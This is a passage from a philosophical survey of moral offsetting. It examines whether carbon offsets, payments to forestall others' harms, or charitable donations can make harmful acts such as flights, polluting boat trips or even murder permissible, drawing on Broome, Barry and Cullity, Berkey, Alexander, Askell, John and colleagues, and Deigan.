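The result depends heavily on the length of the delay. If offsets took effect thirty years late on average, as slow-growing trees might, the figure would be about 130 hours. The arithmetic also spreads the harm evenly over the thousand years, although much of the carbon dioxide leaves the air well before then. Using Broome's higher estimate of about seven years of life lost would raise the four hours to about 60. These are still small amounts for a whole lifetime, but Barry and Cullity's four hours looks like the low end of a wide range.

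Stefánsson has a different objection, which draws on Barry and Cullity's claim that even the smallest risk can lack an adequate justification. If someone offsets a Sunday drive only at the end of their life, the people at risk in between could ask for a justification, and the driver would not have a good one if they just couldn't be bothered to offset sooner. Someone who takes this objection seriously could avoid raising the risk to people who live soon by offsetting before they emit.

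Elson concedes that if people who offset move risk from later generations to earlier ones, his defence fails and offsetting could be unjust. But he doubts that they do. A plane will almost certainly fly whether or not he buys a ticket, so his purchase matters mainly as a signal that helps keep the route running. Buying an offset is also a signal, which helps keep a tree-planting scheme in business. He sees no clear reason to expect either effect to come sooner.

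Mintz-Woo argues that one passenger's decision can soon affect what others buy, because airlines adjust prices by algorithm almost immediately when demand changes and the price of oil also responds quickly, whereas trees take decades to remove carbon. In his rejoinder, Elson accepts that prices respond quickly but denies that emissions always fall as a result. An airline might respond to weak demand with a sale, and governments may keep a steelworks open for political reasons. He also thinks the timing is hard to compare, because skipping a flight has a very small chance of preventing a lot of emissions soon, while planting a tree has a much better chance of removing a little over many years.

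Mintz-Woo's argument is stronger, at least for trees. A small chance of a large saving still counts in an expected total, and most of that saving would come early. Elson's uncertainty about timing is a reason to doubt whether offsetting is unjust, but it doesn't justify assuming that the delays are equal.

### What each side has to accept

Critics of offsetting have to explain why their objection doesn't apply to almost everything people do. Broome pointed out to Stefánsson that a walk might also cause a storm, yet nobody thinks walking is unjust. Stefánsson answers that the effect of a walk on the weather is largely theoretical, whereas there is good evidence that emissions do harm, so we should be more confident that someone who emits and offsets harms somebody than that someone who takes a walk does. But in the lottery with a hundred people, you can be 99 percent sure that shaking the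 bag will change who the victim is, so if confidence is what matters, shaking the bag is a serious wrong.

Barry and Cullity make a similar point about pressing the button at a pedestrian crossing, which changes the timing of many drivers' journeys and so, eventually, who has an accident. They don't treat this as a refutation, because redistributing harm might still be objectionable, but they think worsening someone's prospects is surely more serious. Stefánsson also notes that a critic could accept that ordinary acts breach the duty not to harm too. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill have argued that ordinary acts such as going for a walk are very likely to harm someone in the very long run. If so, nobody can fulfil a duty never to harm anyone, except perhaps by doing nothing. The objection to offsetting would then stand, but offsetting would be no worse in this respect than other ordinary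 acts.

The problem extends to ways of reducing emissions. Elson observes that manufacturing a bicycle or a heat pump also produces emissions, which move storms around. Skipping this year's conference to fly to next year's moves them too. Mintz-Woo tries to avoid this result with a more moderate view, that moving harm from some people to others is justified when it lowers the total expected harm. Buying a bicycle to replace a car passes this test, while flying and offsetting fails because at best it leaves the total unchanged. He regards the injustice of moving harm as more of a tie-breaker than a decisive reason. But a traveller who removed a tenth more carbon than the flight emitted would lower the total, so this would seem to pass too. His view therefore appears to rule out only offsets that are no larger than the emissions.

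Defenders of offsetting have to give up Broome's original claim that someone who offsets all their emissions does no harm to anyone through them. According to Elson, Broome no longer holds it, and his current view is closer to Elson's. Defenders can still make the weaker claim that offsetting need not make anyone's prospects worse. But they must then accept that Nikita may cause a stranger's death, owe the family nothing, and have done no injustice. They must also accept that this verdict depends on what she could have known. If forecasters could one day tell her that her flight would send a cyclone to a particular city, planting the trees would no longer protect her from the charge of injustice.

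In *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good*, Maheshwari (2022) argues that a person whose offsets remove only some of the risks their emissions impose on others may still fulfil some of the duties they owe to particular people. If so, someone whose offsets come late might fulfil their duties to later generations but not to the people who bear the added risk in the meantime.

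## Is paying someone else not to cause harm as good as removing it?

Broome counts preventing someone else from emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide (forestalling) as equal to removing a tonne from the air (sequestering). Barry and Cullity disagree, so they defend only sequestering. They think someone who offsets by forestalling is usually still responsible for the whole risk their own emissions create.

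### Three boat trips

Barry and Cullity (2021) made this distinction in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, which asks when a risky action becomes permissible because the same person also lowers the risk by an equal amount. Their examples take place on the river where Meg keeps her motorboat. One boat trip releases enough toxin to cause one expected cancer death in the town downstream. Berkey (2024), in *When Is It Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, puts this at 100 units of toxin, and his numbers make the cases easier to compare. With Meg as the boater in each, the cases are:

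- **Boating and Extracting.** Meg goes boating, which releases 100 units. She also runs an extractor that removes 100 units.
- **Business Opportunity.** The people downstream pool their money and hire Meg to remove 100 units. She does the job, then goes boating and puts 100 units back.
- **Boating and Buying Off.** Meg's neighbour Ned plans to go boating without an extractor. Meg pays him to cancel his trip, then goes boating herself.

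In every case the river ends up with as much toxin as if Meg had done nothing, but Barry and Cullity think only the first case is permissible. By "permissible" they mean that the risk doesn't make what Meg does wrong, though something else about it might.

To explain the difference, Barry and Cullity compare Meg's actions with several baselines. The Standard Baseline is the risk people would face if she did none of the things in question. It explains why Boating and Extracting is permissible, since the town is in no more danger than if she had stayed at home. But Meg also passes this test in the other two cases, so explaining why her actions there are wrong requires further baselines.

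The Moralized Baseline is the risk that people would face if Meg did only what she already had a duty to do. In Business Opportunity she has agreed to remove 100 units, so her boat trip should be compared with a river that is 100 units cleaner, and by that comparison it adds one expected death. A risk reduction that you already owe doesn't count as an offset, just as a company with a legal duty to clean up an oil spill can't count the clean-up as an offset for its next spill.

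This doesn't explain what is wrong with Boating and Buying Off, because Meg may have had no duty to spend her own money on keeping Ned at home. For that case Barry and Cullity introduce the Attributional Baseline, the risk that people would face if neither Meg nor the person she stops had acted. If both boats had stayed in the dock, nobody would have added any toxin. Meg adds 100 units, so she is answerable for one expected death. Paying off another polluter therefore doesn't reduce the risk she is answerable for either.

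Meg has to avoid imposing excessive risk relative to each of these baselines, and to a fourth that combines them for more complicated cases. Barry and Cullity call the whole test the Principle of Aggregate Risk-Imposition.

*Big business greenwash or a climate saviour?*, an article for the general public in The Conversation, gives a simpler version of the argument. If I speed through a crowded area for fun, paying my neighbour not to speed along the same route doesn't mean I endanger nobody. By speeding in his place, I become responsible for a risk that would otherwise have been his responsibility.

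### Which carbon offsets remove anything?

Planting trees counts as sequestering if the carbon stays out of the air. So does capturing carbon dioxide with machines and storing it permanently. The wind farms and cooking stoves that Broome discusses count as forestalling. Paying a landowner not to clear a forest would presumably be forestalling too, even though it involves trees.

Many official schemes don't distinguish between paying others not to emit carbon and removing it. According to The Conversation, Australia's regulator issues carbon credits to companies that install more efficient technology, and a coal-fired power station can buy those credits to offset its own emissions. Barry and Cullity compare this to a mining company that pays another company not to release mercury into the groundwater and then releases mercury itself.

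They still think selling such credits may be worth encouraging if it cuts emissions effectively. A wind farm slows global warming regardless of who pays for it or why. They object to buyers who treat the payment as permission to emit. In his abstract for Stockholm University's *Higher Seminar in Practical Philosophy* (2022), Barry says only that people "typically" can't offset by forestalling, which leaves room for exceptions.

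This question matters a great deal outside the carbon debate, because many harms can't be removed once someone has caused them. Deigan's ways of making up for an increase in harm include promoting veganism and paying others not to buy animal products, both of which forestall harm by other people rather than remove harm already done.

### Who is to blame, Meg or Ned?

Some philosophers would defend Meg's deal with Ned. In *Who's Responsible for Offset Harms?*, Chappell (2020) discusses a similar puzzle, which he credits to the philosopher Caspar Hare. A woman with a barrel of toxic waste sees her neighbour about to pour his barrel into the river. She pays him to dispose of it safely, then dumps hers, which ruins a farm downstream.

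Chappell thinks the neighbour is responsible, even though he dumped nothing. If the woman had never been there, he would have ruined the farm himself. If he had never been there, she would have found a safe way to get rid of her barrel. There were two barrels, and the woman and the neighbour should each have dealt with one. She paid for the safe disposal of one barrel, but he didn't pay for either.

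Hare disagreed in the comments, arguing that after paying her neighbour, the woman could have gone home and the farm would have been fine. He compared her to someone who pulls a swimmer into a boat as a shark approaches, then throws the swimmer back because a bystander offers $10. The shark would have eaten the swimmer if the boat had never come, but the rescuer is still to blame.

Chappell accepts this verdict about the shark, but thinks it may not apply when the harm is small and widely spread. If the barrel leaked slowly and slightly damaged each of many farms, the woman might have no duty to improve matters, only not to make them worse. He thinks carbon offsetting is closer to this case.

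Hare's side seems more convincing for carbon, where the harm is a risk of death spread over many people. Spreading that risk over more people doesn't obviously transfer the responsibility to Ned.

Chappell's argument also depends on the neighbour being at fault. Ned, who wants to poison a town for fun, is at fault, but a poor family that cooks dinner on an inefficient stove is not. A traveller who offsets a flight by buying the family a better stove can still say that nobody is worse off overall, but can't plausibly blame the family for the flight. Barry and Cullity's Attributional Baseline excludes credit for preventing anyone else's risk, whether or not that person would have done wrong. The family had a good excuse for its emissions, while the traveller is flying for a holiday and has none. That is a reason to deny the traveller credit, even if doing so may seem harsh when the traveller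 has helped the family.

Chappell was unsure about a further version in which a philanthropist would have paid the neighbour if the woman hadn't. In that case, there would have been no dumping without her. Her payment therefore lacks additionality, which requires that the benefit would not have happened without the payment. Spiekermann writes in *Causal and Moral Additionality in Carbon Offsetting* that a project has to make the difference to whether emissions fall. A forestaller who fails this test has only added to the harm, and even Chappell's defence becomes doubtful.

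### Did Meg already owe the extraction?

In *No Special Morality for Carbon Emitting*, Hill argues from the opposite direction that even Boating and Extracting is wrong. He imagines a gun with a switch that dissolves bullets other people have already fired. You fire into a crowd because you're curious about how the gun works, knowing some people will die. You leave the switch on long enough to save one person for each one you kill.

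The shooting is clearly wrong, even though you, like the wedding guest with the helmets, aren't trying to kill anyone and you pass both baselines. You pass the Standard Baseline because the expected number of deaths is the same as if you had stayed away. You pass the Attributional Baseline because the other shooters have already fired and you aren't stopping them from doing anything.

Barry and Cullity could say that you ought to use the switch anyway, since it saves lives and requires no sacrifice from you. You would then earn no credit under the Moralized Baseline for the lives you save. Hill replies that the same is true of Meg. If running the extractor requires no sacrifice from her, she ought to run it whether or not she goes boating. Her boat trip then makes the town less safe than it should have been, so either both acts pass the Moralized Baseline or neither does.

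This is a serious problem for the boating example, and charging Meg for the extraction may not solve it. In some of Berkey's cases, removing 100 units costs $100 and prevents one expected death, and a person who can save a life for $100 arguably ought to do it.

Carbon removal is different because it is much worse value for money. At Broome's figures of $10 and four hours of life per tonne, saving one year of life costs about $22,000. Few people would think anyone already has a duty to spend their money that way. So the Moralized Baseline probably doesn't stop carbon removal from counting as an offset, even if it stops Meg's extraction from counting.

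Hill nevertheless thinks his own lifetime emissions are permissible, with or without offsets. To avoid them, he would have to change his diet, stop driving and turn down jobs that required him to fly, to prevent the loss of about six months of life. A boater, by contrast, causes one expected death per trip and could easily find something else to do. Hill thinks the permissibility of both acts depends on the size of the sacrifice and the size of the harm, and that offsetting doesn't change whether either is permissible.

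### Berkey's three options

Berkey thinks forestalling can count under some conditions. He agrees that Meg acts wrongly in Boating and Buying Off if toxin extractors don't exist. Without them, nobody could permissibly go boating, and Ned's willingness to do wrong shouldn't give Meg a permission she would otherwise lack, especially not for her own enjoyment.

Now suppose that Meg can hire an extractor for $100, and Ned will also stay at home for $100. Meg doesn't need Ned's bad intentions to boat permissibly, because she could pay for the extraction instead. Berkey accepts that paying Ned may still be wrong, but thinks it is much less seriously wrong than when there is no extractor. On Barry and Cullity's view, it is equally wrong in both cases, because Meg exceeds the Attributional Baseline by 100 units in each.

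Berkey thinks paying Ned becomes more objectionable if he will accept $50 instead of $100. The town is no worse off, but Meg saves $50 because her neighbour was willing to endanger people. Berkey's principle is that one person's wrongful intentions shouldn't make it cheaper or easier for someone else to take risks permissibly.

His main example combines the two methods. The river already contains 1,000 units of toxin, enough to cause ten expected deaths, and Meg is choosing how to offset her trip.

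| Meg's offset | Cost | Meg's boat adds | Ned's boat adds | Extractor removes | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract 100 units | $100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1,100 |
| Pay Ned to stay at home | $50 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1,100 |
| Pay Ned and extract 50 units | $100 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 1,050 |

The people downstream should clearly prefer the third option, since it costs Meg the same as the first and spares them half an expected death. But on Barry and Cullity's view, Meg may choose the first option and not the third.

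In the first option Meg doesn't stop Ned, and the river contains 1,100 units, including his 100. It would contain the same amount without her, so under the Attributional Baseline she counts as adding no harm. In the third option she does stop him, so the baseline leaves out his trip and falls to 1,000. The river ends up with 1,050 units, and she counts as imposing half an expected death on the town. Berkey concludes that a view with this result must be mistaken, and that permissible offsets don't all have to meet the Attributional Baseline.

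He proposes instead that anyone who imposes a risk must spend at least as much on offsetting as it would cost to remove the whole risk by sequestering. They should spend that money on whatever mix of sequestering and forestalling lowers the total risk most. Meg must therefore spend $100, and if she goes boating she should pay Ned and put the remaining $50 towards extraction.

Barry and Cullity do not appear to have published a reply. Berkey notes that they suggest at one point that forestalling might be justified if it is needed to reduce the overall risk. But they also discuss a case where someone lowers the overall risk by forestalling, and they judge that this isn't enough.

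They could point out that for $150 Meg could both pay Ned and extract 100 units, which would leave the river at 1,000 and satisfy every baseline. They could add that Ned is responsible for the extra 100 units in the first option, whereas Meg is responsible for the extra 50 in the third. This answer is coherent, but if Meg is only willing to spend $100, under their rule she must choose the option that leaves more poison in the water, which is worse for the town.

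Berkey seems to be right about the mixed option. But his example doesn't show that forestalling harm is as good as removing it, because under his own rule Meg may pay Ned $50 only if she doesn't keep the money she saves by doing so.

For carbon, Berkey's rule could heavily favour forestalling. Suppose removing a tonne costs $100 and preventing a tonne with better stoves costs $10. A traveller who emits two tonnes would have to spend $200, which could remove two tonnes from the air or prevent twenty. Under the rule, the traveller should spend the money on stoves if they really work, while Barry and Cullity would give no credit for preventing any of the twenty tonnes.

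### Are offsets too cheap?

Berkey draws a more radical conclusion about the price. He assumes for the sake of argument that it is wrong to produce "luxury emissions", roughly those that aren't needed to meet basic needs, without offsetting them. Most people who produce such emissions don't offset them, which leaves the cheapest opportunities, including places to plant trees, to the few who do. If everyone offset, buyers would soon use up these opportunities and the price would rise.

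So people who offset at today's price save money because other people are doing wrong. Berkey objects to this for the same reason he objects to Meg's $50 saving. His rule therefore requires them to spend what sequestering would cost if everyone offset their luxury emissions. He admits that this price is hard to estimate, partly because people who had to offset would probably also emit less, which would hold the price down somewhat. But he expects it to be much higher than today's, so conscientious people should buy far more offsets than sellers say they need.

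Suppose offsets cost $10 a tonne now but would cost $50 if everyone offset. Someone who emits ten tonnes would owe $500 at the higher price, enough to remove fifty tonnes at today's price. The $500 wouldn't depend on how many other people offset, but it would remove more tonnes if fewer did, because offsets would be cheaper.

This argument is weaker than the one about the river. When Meg pays Ned, she stops him from endangering the town and then endangers it herself. But someone who buys a cheap removal offset doesn't take a wrongdoer's place. If the offset works and comes early enough, it leaves nobody with worse prospects, whatever it cost.

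It also isn't clear that saving money through other people's wrongdoing is always objectionable. Suppose many owners of dangerous dogs wrongly refuse to buy muzzles, so shops cut the price. A responsible owner who buys a muzzle at the lower price has made the dog just as safe, and doesn't seem to owe anyone the difference. Berkey would need to explain why carbon removal is different. Berkey could answer that people who can afford luxury emissions ought to do more about climate change when others do less, but that would be a duty to make up for other people's failures, on top of any duty to offset one's own emissions.

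## If small wrongs can be offset, why not murder?

Berkey disagrees with Barry and Cullity about which payments count as offsets, but all three think some offsets can make a risky act permissible. If a modest payment can make a flight permissible, it isn't obvious why a much larger one couldn't make a murder permissible.

### The general case for offsetting

*The Offsetting Puzzle*, a post from the philosopher Michael Huemer's newsletter Fake Nous, sets out a simple argument for offsetting:

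1. Doing neither the bad act nor the offset is permissible.
2. Doing both is better than doing neither.
3. If one option is permissible and another is better, then the better one is permissible too.
4. Therefore, doing both is permissible.

Askell's *Can we offset immorality?* illustrates this reasoning with a steak. Suppose eating it causes 10 units of expected harm to future cows, and the diner gives $50 to an animal charity, which does 50 units of good. The world is then better than if the diner had skipped the steak and kept the money. The same argument applies to Nikita's flight, if her trees absorb more carbon than the flight emits. But it also seems to apply to someone who kills a hated neighbour and then gives enough to charity to save several strangers.

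Alexander worked through a murder of this kind in *Ethics Offsets*. He put the average cost of saving a life through global health charities at $3,340, and multiplied it by a hundred to be very sure of saving at least one. In his example, a millionaire with $334,000 to spare wants to kill a man he dislikes. The death will look like a heart attack, so it won't frighten anyone or lead to an investigation. The victim has no dependants and no friends who will grieve. The killer has a terminal illness, so any effect of the murder on his character will be brief.

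Alexander also considered having the killer pay for the side effects instead of assuming them away. If the police waste time on the case, the killer can give them enough to hire extra officers. If the residents are scared, he can pay their taxes. If someone objects that a stranger abroad is no substitute for the victim, the killer can save a local person, or ten. Alexander's best remaining objection was that the killer crosses a "Schelling fence", a line that people keep to because everyone recognises it, and that less careful people might follow. But the killer could keep the murder secret, or perhaps offset this effect too.

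John and colleagues give a similar example. Marvin loves arson and burns down a house with a family of six inside. He then gives a large sum to improve the fire safety of new buildings in poor countries, which prevents at least as many similar deaths. Like Nikita, he hopes that preventing at least as much harm of the same kind to other people makes the first act permissible. Marvin clearly acts wrongly, whether or not he donates.

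Askell suggests three replies for people who judge acts by the harm they do. First, the worse an act is, the less likely it is that doing it and offsetting it is the best option. Second, a society where people routinely offset their crimes would be terrible to live in. Third, someone who makes a habit of offsetting will probably do more harm than someone who tries to behave well. She thinks these replies show that we can offset trivial wrongs at most, but it worries her that they all depend on facts that could have been different. She is right to worry, because the murder by Alexander's millionaire still seems wrong even though he has no time to form a habit and nobody will imitate him.

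A better response is to reject the third step of the argument. Broome's surgeon may do nothing, and killing the visitor would be wrong even though it would improve the world. The step can fail even when nobody does any harm. Theron Pummer's *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* discusses a case from Joe Horton in which you can save either one or two children from death by sacrificing your arms. Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so great. Saving only one child is better than saving neither, but it seems wrong because saving both would require no greater sacrifice.

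Without the third step, the argument no longer justifies either Marvin's arson or Nikita's flight, so anyone who wants to treat the two differently needs another reason.

We could demand larger offsets. Foerster mentions the view that the moral reason to do the good act might have to be two or three times as strong as the reason not to do the bad one. Many people think killing is worse than failing to save, so saving one life would not offset a murder. But demanding more only raises the price of offsetting a murder, and by Alexander's figures, $334,000 already saves about a hundred people.

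### Alexander's later answer

In *Axiology, Morality, Law* (2017), Alexander gave a different answer: "you can offset axiology, but not morality". Axiology is the study of which states of the world are better than others. He uses "morality" more narrowly than usual, to mean rules that ordinary people can follow and that communities rely on for trust. If we considered only the state of the world, murdering an annoying neighbour would be no worse than failing to pay for a treatment that would save a child in Uganda. But there is a moral rule against murder, and no rule that requires the donation.

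On this view, emitting carbon makes the world worse but breaks no moral rule, so a person can make up for it by improving the world in some other way. Murder does break a moral rule, and Alexander doubts that anyone can calculate how much harm breaking the rule does. He therefore prefers to keep morality and axiology on separate levels instead of deciding how much good would make up for breaking a rule.

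This differs from Askell's distinction between trivial and serious wrongs. Suppose someone builds a power plant that emits a million tonnes of carbon a year, then prevents 1.1 million tonnes of emissions elsewhere. Alexander can't imagine anyone objecting. Spitting in a stranger's face does far less harm, but he would be uncomfortable offsetting it by donating to a fund that stops other people from spitting at strangers.

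Alexander makes an exception for enormous gains. In a talk, Askell described a woman who gives her sister a paper cut, then makes up for it by spending her life helping others and saving thousands of people. Alexander accepts this, and he would also accept a murder that cured cancer forever. He is less comfortable with making up for the paper cut by preventing one somewhere else, which is closer to offsetting a tonne of carbon with another tonne.

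The cancer example could describe either of two cases, which many people would judge differently. In the first, murder is the only way to get the cure. In the second, the killer could provide the cure without murdering anyone, but chooses to murder someone as well. Only the second case is like offsetting, and it is much harder to accept.

Another difficulty with Alexander's view, which he calls "hand-wavy", is that it makes permissibility depend on what a community happens to expect. He thinks people can offset eating meat because nobody expects them to abstain, but he admits that this could interfere with activists who are trying to establish a rule against it. If they succeeded, a donation would no longer make eating meat permissible, even though the animals suffered no more than before. And in a town where everyone expected factories to poison the river, a factory owner could offset the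 poisoning.

In *Three kinds of offsetting* (2018), Chappell tried to improve on an earlier answer by appealing to rights. He suggested that people can offset diffuse harms but not violations of a particular person's rights. For example, we have a right not to be murdered by our neighbours, but no right that they not breathe out carbon dioxide. On his view, this difference doesn't depend on local expectations. A commenter objected that a factory that dumps a lot of mercury in a river also does diffuse harm, yet it seems to wrong the people who are hurt, even though nobody knows in advance who they will be. The commenter later added the example of people who fire guns in a town to celebrate. Chappell replied that he would have to think about it more.

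These examples are a serious problem for anyone who uses Chappell's distinction to defend flying. A flight also creates small risks of death for many people, so calling its harm diffuse doesn't show that nobody has a right against it.

Chan and Crummett (2019), in *Moral Indulgences*, appeal instead to universalizability, which roughly means that an act is permissible only if everyone could act on the same principle. They think this explains why someone who pollutes more than their fair share may make up for it with a large carbon offset, while someone who murders one person may not make up for it by saving two others. Everyone could clearly accept the first practice, but the second is harder to rule out. If every murderer saved two people, fewer people would die than if nobody murdered or saved anyone, so the test has to give weight to something besides the number of deaths, such as being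 safe from deliberate attack.

### The impossibility result

John and colleagues doubt that any moral theory can plausibly permit Nikita's flight and condemn Marvin's arson. They prove that the following five principles can't all be true:

- **Minimal Offsetting.** At least one act that would otherwise be wrong becomes permissible if the person adds an on-target offset, which spares people other than the victims a similar harm.
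- **No Extreme Offsets.** At least one act is so wrong that no possible offset would make it permissible.
- **Non-Arbitrariness.** If an offset can make one act permissible, then some offset, perhaps a larger one, can do the same for any act that is only negligibly more wrong.
- **Transitivity.** If one wrong is at least as serious as a second, and the second is at least as serious as a third, the first is also at least as serious as the third.
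- **Deontic Density.** If one act is noticeably more wrong than another, there is a possible act whose wrongness lies between them.

If Minimal Offsetting is true, a person can offset some minor wrong. By Deontic Density and Transitivity, a series of acts leads from this wrong to an act as terrible as you like, with each act only very slightly more wrong than the one before. By Non-Arbitrariness, a person who can offset one act in the series can also offset the next, so they can offset every act in it. A person can therefore offset any act, however terrible, which contradicts No Extreme Offsets.

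Deontic Density alone doesn't guarantee such a series. There is always another number between one and infinity, but repeatedly adding one never reaches infinity, and grave wrongs might be out of reach in the same way. An example about risk helps to fill this gap. The series starts with giving someone a paper cut and ends with murdering them. Each act in between may turn out to be harmless, but is slightly more likely to be a murder than the one before. With a million steps, each adds about a one-in-a-million chance of murder. As long as wrongness increases smoothly with that chance, each act is only slightly worse than the one before.

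The result applies only to offsets that benefit people other than the victims. It doesn't cover Hiroki catching the brick before it hits Gemma, or paying her hospital bills afterwards. John and colleagues apply it to carbon because they think Nikita's flight and her trees affect different people. Someone who thinks her trees prevent the harm can reject Minimal Offsetting, accept the other four principles, and still think her flight is permissible.

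### Which principle should go?

Rejecting No Extreme Offsets would mean that a large enough donation could make even genocide permissible, which John and colleagues consider absurd. Rejecting Transitivity is not much more attractive. Some philosophers doubt that "better than" is transitive because of puzzle cases, but John and colleagues see no similar cases for how seriously wrong an act is. They add that people who think wrongness has no degrees face the same problem, because the proof also works with another measure of how bad an act is, such as how much harm it does or how blameworthy the person is.

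Someone might instead reject Deontic Density and hold that grave wrongs form a separate class, far worse than all other wrongs. John and colleagues call such views Clump Theories. If murder belongs to this class, that could explain why people can offset lesser wrongs but not murder.

It is hard to find a boundary between kinds of wrongs that leaves a gap in seriousness between them. John and colleagues consider the boundary between first-degree manslaughter, where the killer intended to injure the victim severely, and second-degree manslaughter, where the killer was only reckless. Someone who commits the first with a weak intention and many mitigating circumstances may act no worse than someone who commits the second and is extraordinarily reckless and vicious.

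Risk creates a bigger problem. Firing a gun into a crowd is less wrong than certain murder, and presumably becomes less wrong as the chance of killing someone falls. Acts with different chances of killing someone therefore seem to fill the gap. To preserve the gap, a Clump Theorist would have to find an exact probability at which a tiny extra risk makes an act far worse. Treating every chance of killing as equally grave would avoid this, but driving to the shops would then be seriously wrong, since it carries a small chance of killing someone.

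The gap also disappears if killing is ever justified. Suppose it is permissible to kill one person if that is the only way to save 1,000. Then killing one to save 999 is presumably only slightly wrong, killing one to save 998 is a little worse, and so on down to killing for no reason. Absolutists, who think killing is wrong no matter how many people it would save, can reject this argument. But most people are not absolutists, and John and colleagues think absolutism has abhorrent implications in other cases.

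A Kantian might distinguish between kinds of duty. According to Foerster, Kantian ethics allows something like offsetting for imperfect duties, which we must fulfil only some of the time. If you are required to help either Ben or Gail, then helping Gail makes it permissible not to help Ben. Perfect duties, such as the duty not to harm people intentionally, can't be offset this way. On this view, Marvin acts wrongly, but Nikita's flying isn't obviously permissible, because flying is not just a failure to help someone.

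John and colleagues would give up Minimal Offsetting. They compare offsetting a flight to punching a colleague in the face and then giving a large sum to an anti-bullying charity. Few people would think the donation makes the punch permissible. Carbon offsetting may seem different only because many of the people harmed by emissions are poor strangers or not yet born, which makes it easy to be biased. They also suspect that we confuse thinking Nikita ought to plant trees if she flies with thinking she does nothing wrong by flying if she plants them.

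Helping someone else's victim might be enough in one special case. The philosopher Victor Tadros has argued that if two wrongdoers can each compensate the other's victim more efficiently than their own, they may have to swap duties. Swapping would let them fulfill their duties to compensate, but it wouldn't make what they did permissible.

Non-Arbitrariness seems the most doubtful principle. Without it, John and colleagues suggest, $10,000 for a workplace safety group might offset breaking a colleague's arm, while even millions wouldn't offset breaking it slightly more egregiously. That would be very strange. But the price could rise steeply as acts got worse, so that the worst acts anyone could offset would require billions. Going from billions to impossible is less strange than going from $10,000 to impossible. There would still be a limit, but we accept limits we can't place exactly in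 other cases. For example, removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, but nobody concludes that a single grain is a heap.

A deeper problem with Non-Arbitrariness is that two acts can be almost equally wrong and have little else in common. Suppose a traveller can offset a short flight by removing carbon, but can't offset a slap that is slightly more wrong. This could be because removing carbon can restore everyone's prospects while a donation does nothing for the person who was slapped, rather than because of the tiny difference in wrongness. John and colleagues would probably answer that Carolina, the mercenary, also restores everyone's prospects by throwing her vest into the crowd, and still acts wrongly. So a defender of offsetting needs to find a difference between acts that better explains why only some can be offset.

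### Deigan's rule against adding to a harm

Deigan gives an account of offsetting that permits some harmful acts without permitting murder. In his main example, an evil person, B, has a machine that is about to give an innocent person, C, a mildly painful zap. The more weight on the machine's scale, which now holds 7 pounds, the more the zap will hurt. A bystander, A, can't stop the zap, and can remove a weight only by adding another or paying a large fee.

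| What A does | Weight on the scale when C is zapped | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 lb | Yes |
| Adds a 1 lb weight | 8 lb | No |
| Adds a 1 lb weight and removes a 2 lb weight | 6 lb | Yes |
| Adds a red 1 lb weight and removes a blue one | 7 lb | Yes |

In the last case, A just prefers blue weights to red ones. C seems to have no more reason to complain than if A had done nothing.

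Deigan argues that A harms C, even though A's behaviour is permissible, whereas Broome says that people who offset their emissions do no harm. Unloading your own gun before you pull the trigger prevents that trigger pull from hurting anyone, but unloading someone else's gun does not. When the zap comes, the red weight is still on the scale, so the pain is worse than it would be without the weight.

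The usual exceptions to the rule against doing harm don't explain why. A doctor may amputate your leg without your permission if that is the only way to save your life, but may not remove your right leg to save your left one. A gains only a preferred colour from swapping the weights, so the swap isn't necessary for any large benefit. Consent doesn't explain it either, because C hasn't given any, and Deigan thinks the swap would be permissible even if C explicitly refused.

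Deigan therefore proposes replacing the rule against doing harm with a rule against making a net positive contribution to a harm. It applies to a person's behaviour as a whole. If A adds two 1-pound weights and removes one, A breaks the rule, though neither addition is by itself the violation. He compares this to breaking a promise, where the wrong may lie in your overall pattern of behaviour rather than any single act. The rule also applies separately to each aspect of a harm. If one scale controlled how much the zap hurt and another controlled how long it lasted, A couldn't move weights from one to the other without C's consent, even if the result was no worse overall.

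Offsetting is possible only if a harm is already coming whatever the person does, and its severity depends on the size of some quantity at a particular time. Before then, the person does one thing that raises the quantity and another that lowers it by at least as much. Suppose B has put 100 milligrams of poison in a well, and the poison will give C a headache. A receives $1,000 for adding another 10 milligrams, then spends $950 on an enzyme that neutralises at least 10 milligrams. C's headache is no worse than it would have been, and A has made $50.

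Suppose that A stops B from zapping C, then zaps C at the same voltage. C suffers exactly as much as if A had stayed away, but A seems to act wrongly. A's zap is a new harm rather than one already on its way, and A is responsible for all of it. Stopping B prevented a different harm, which doesn't reduce A's contribution to this one, so A hasn't offset the zap. Marvin's arson is wrong for the same reason, and so is what Alexander's millionaire does. Marvin contributes everything to the fire that kills the family, and his donation only prevents other fires.

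Deigan's cases fall outside the impossibility result because the offset benefits the victim. The red weight hurts C, and removing the blue weight helps C. So we can accept Deigan's verdicts, reject Minimal Offsetting and keep the other four principles.

His cases do conflict with another of John and colleagues' claims, that on standard non-consequentialist views only harm prevention can make a harmful act permissible. If the red weight still harms C, then removing the blue one is a compensatory offset, but swapping them is permissible. John and colleagues could reply that A prevents the harm, because the swap leaves C no worse off. But C is also no worse off when A replaces B's zap with an identical one, so they would still need to explain why only the weight swap is permissible.

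Deigan can distinguish these cases, but he hasn't fully explained why the distinction matters. Many philosophers base the rule against harming on autonomy, a person's control over their own mind and body. But it is unclear why replacing B's zap with an identical one would interfere with C's autonomy any more than swapping the weights does. Deigan still thinks autonomy is a promising explanation but says it needs more work.

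Deigan's account seems to fit some effects of carbon emissions better than others. Sea levels, for example, depend mainly on how much the planet warms, so a traveller who adds and removes the same amount of carbon at the same time adds little or nothing to their rise. But if Nikita's flight causes one hurricane and her trees prevent another, she is more like the bystander who stops B's zap and gives one of their own, except that she also hurts different people from those she spares. He doesn't decide whether carbon offsetting is permissible, because of difficulties about timing and which harms count as the same. He is also somewhat sceptical that paying other people not to emit counts as offsetting in his sense.

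## Why not refrain and give as well, or give where money does more good?

Even if a payment can make up for some harmful acts, the donor could usually avoid the harm and still make the payment. The money would also usually do more good at a different charity. Either fact might be a reason not to offset.

### Refraining and giving

In *Can we offset immorality?*, Askell names the options open to her steak eater. With 10 units of harm from the steak and 50 units of good from the donation, the totals are:

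| Option | Eats the steak? | Gives $50? | Net effect on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | No | No | 0 |
| Offset | Yes | Yes | +40 |
| Bad | Yes | No | −10 |
| Best | No | Yes | +50 |

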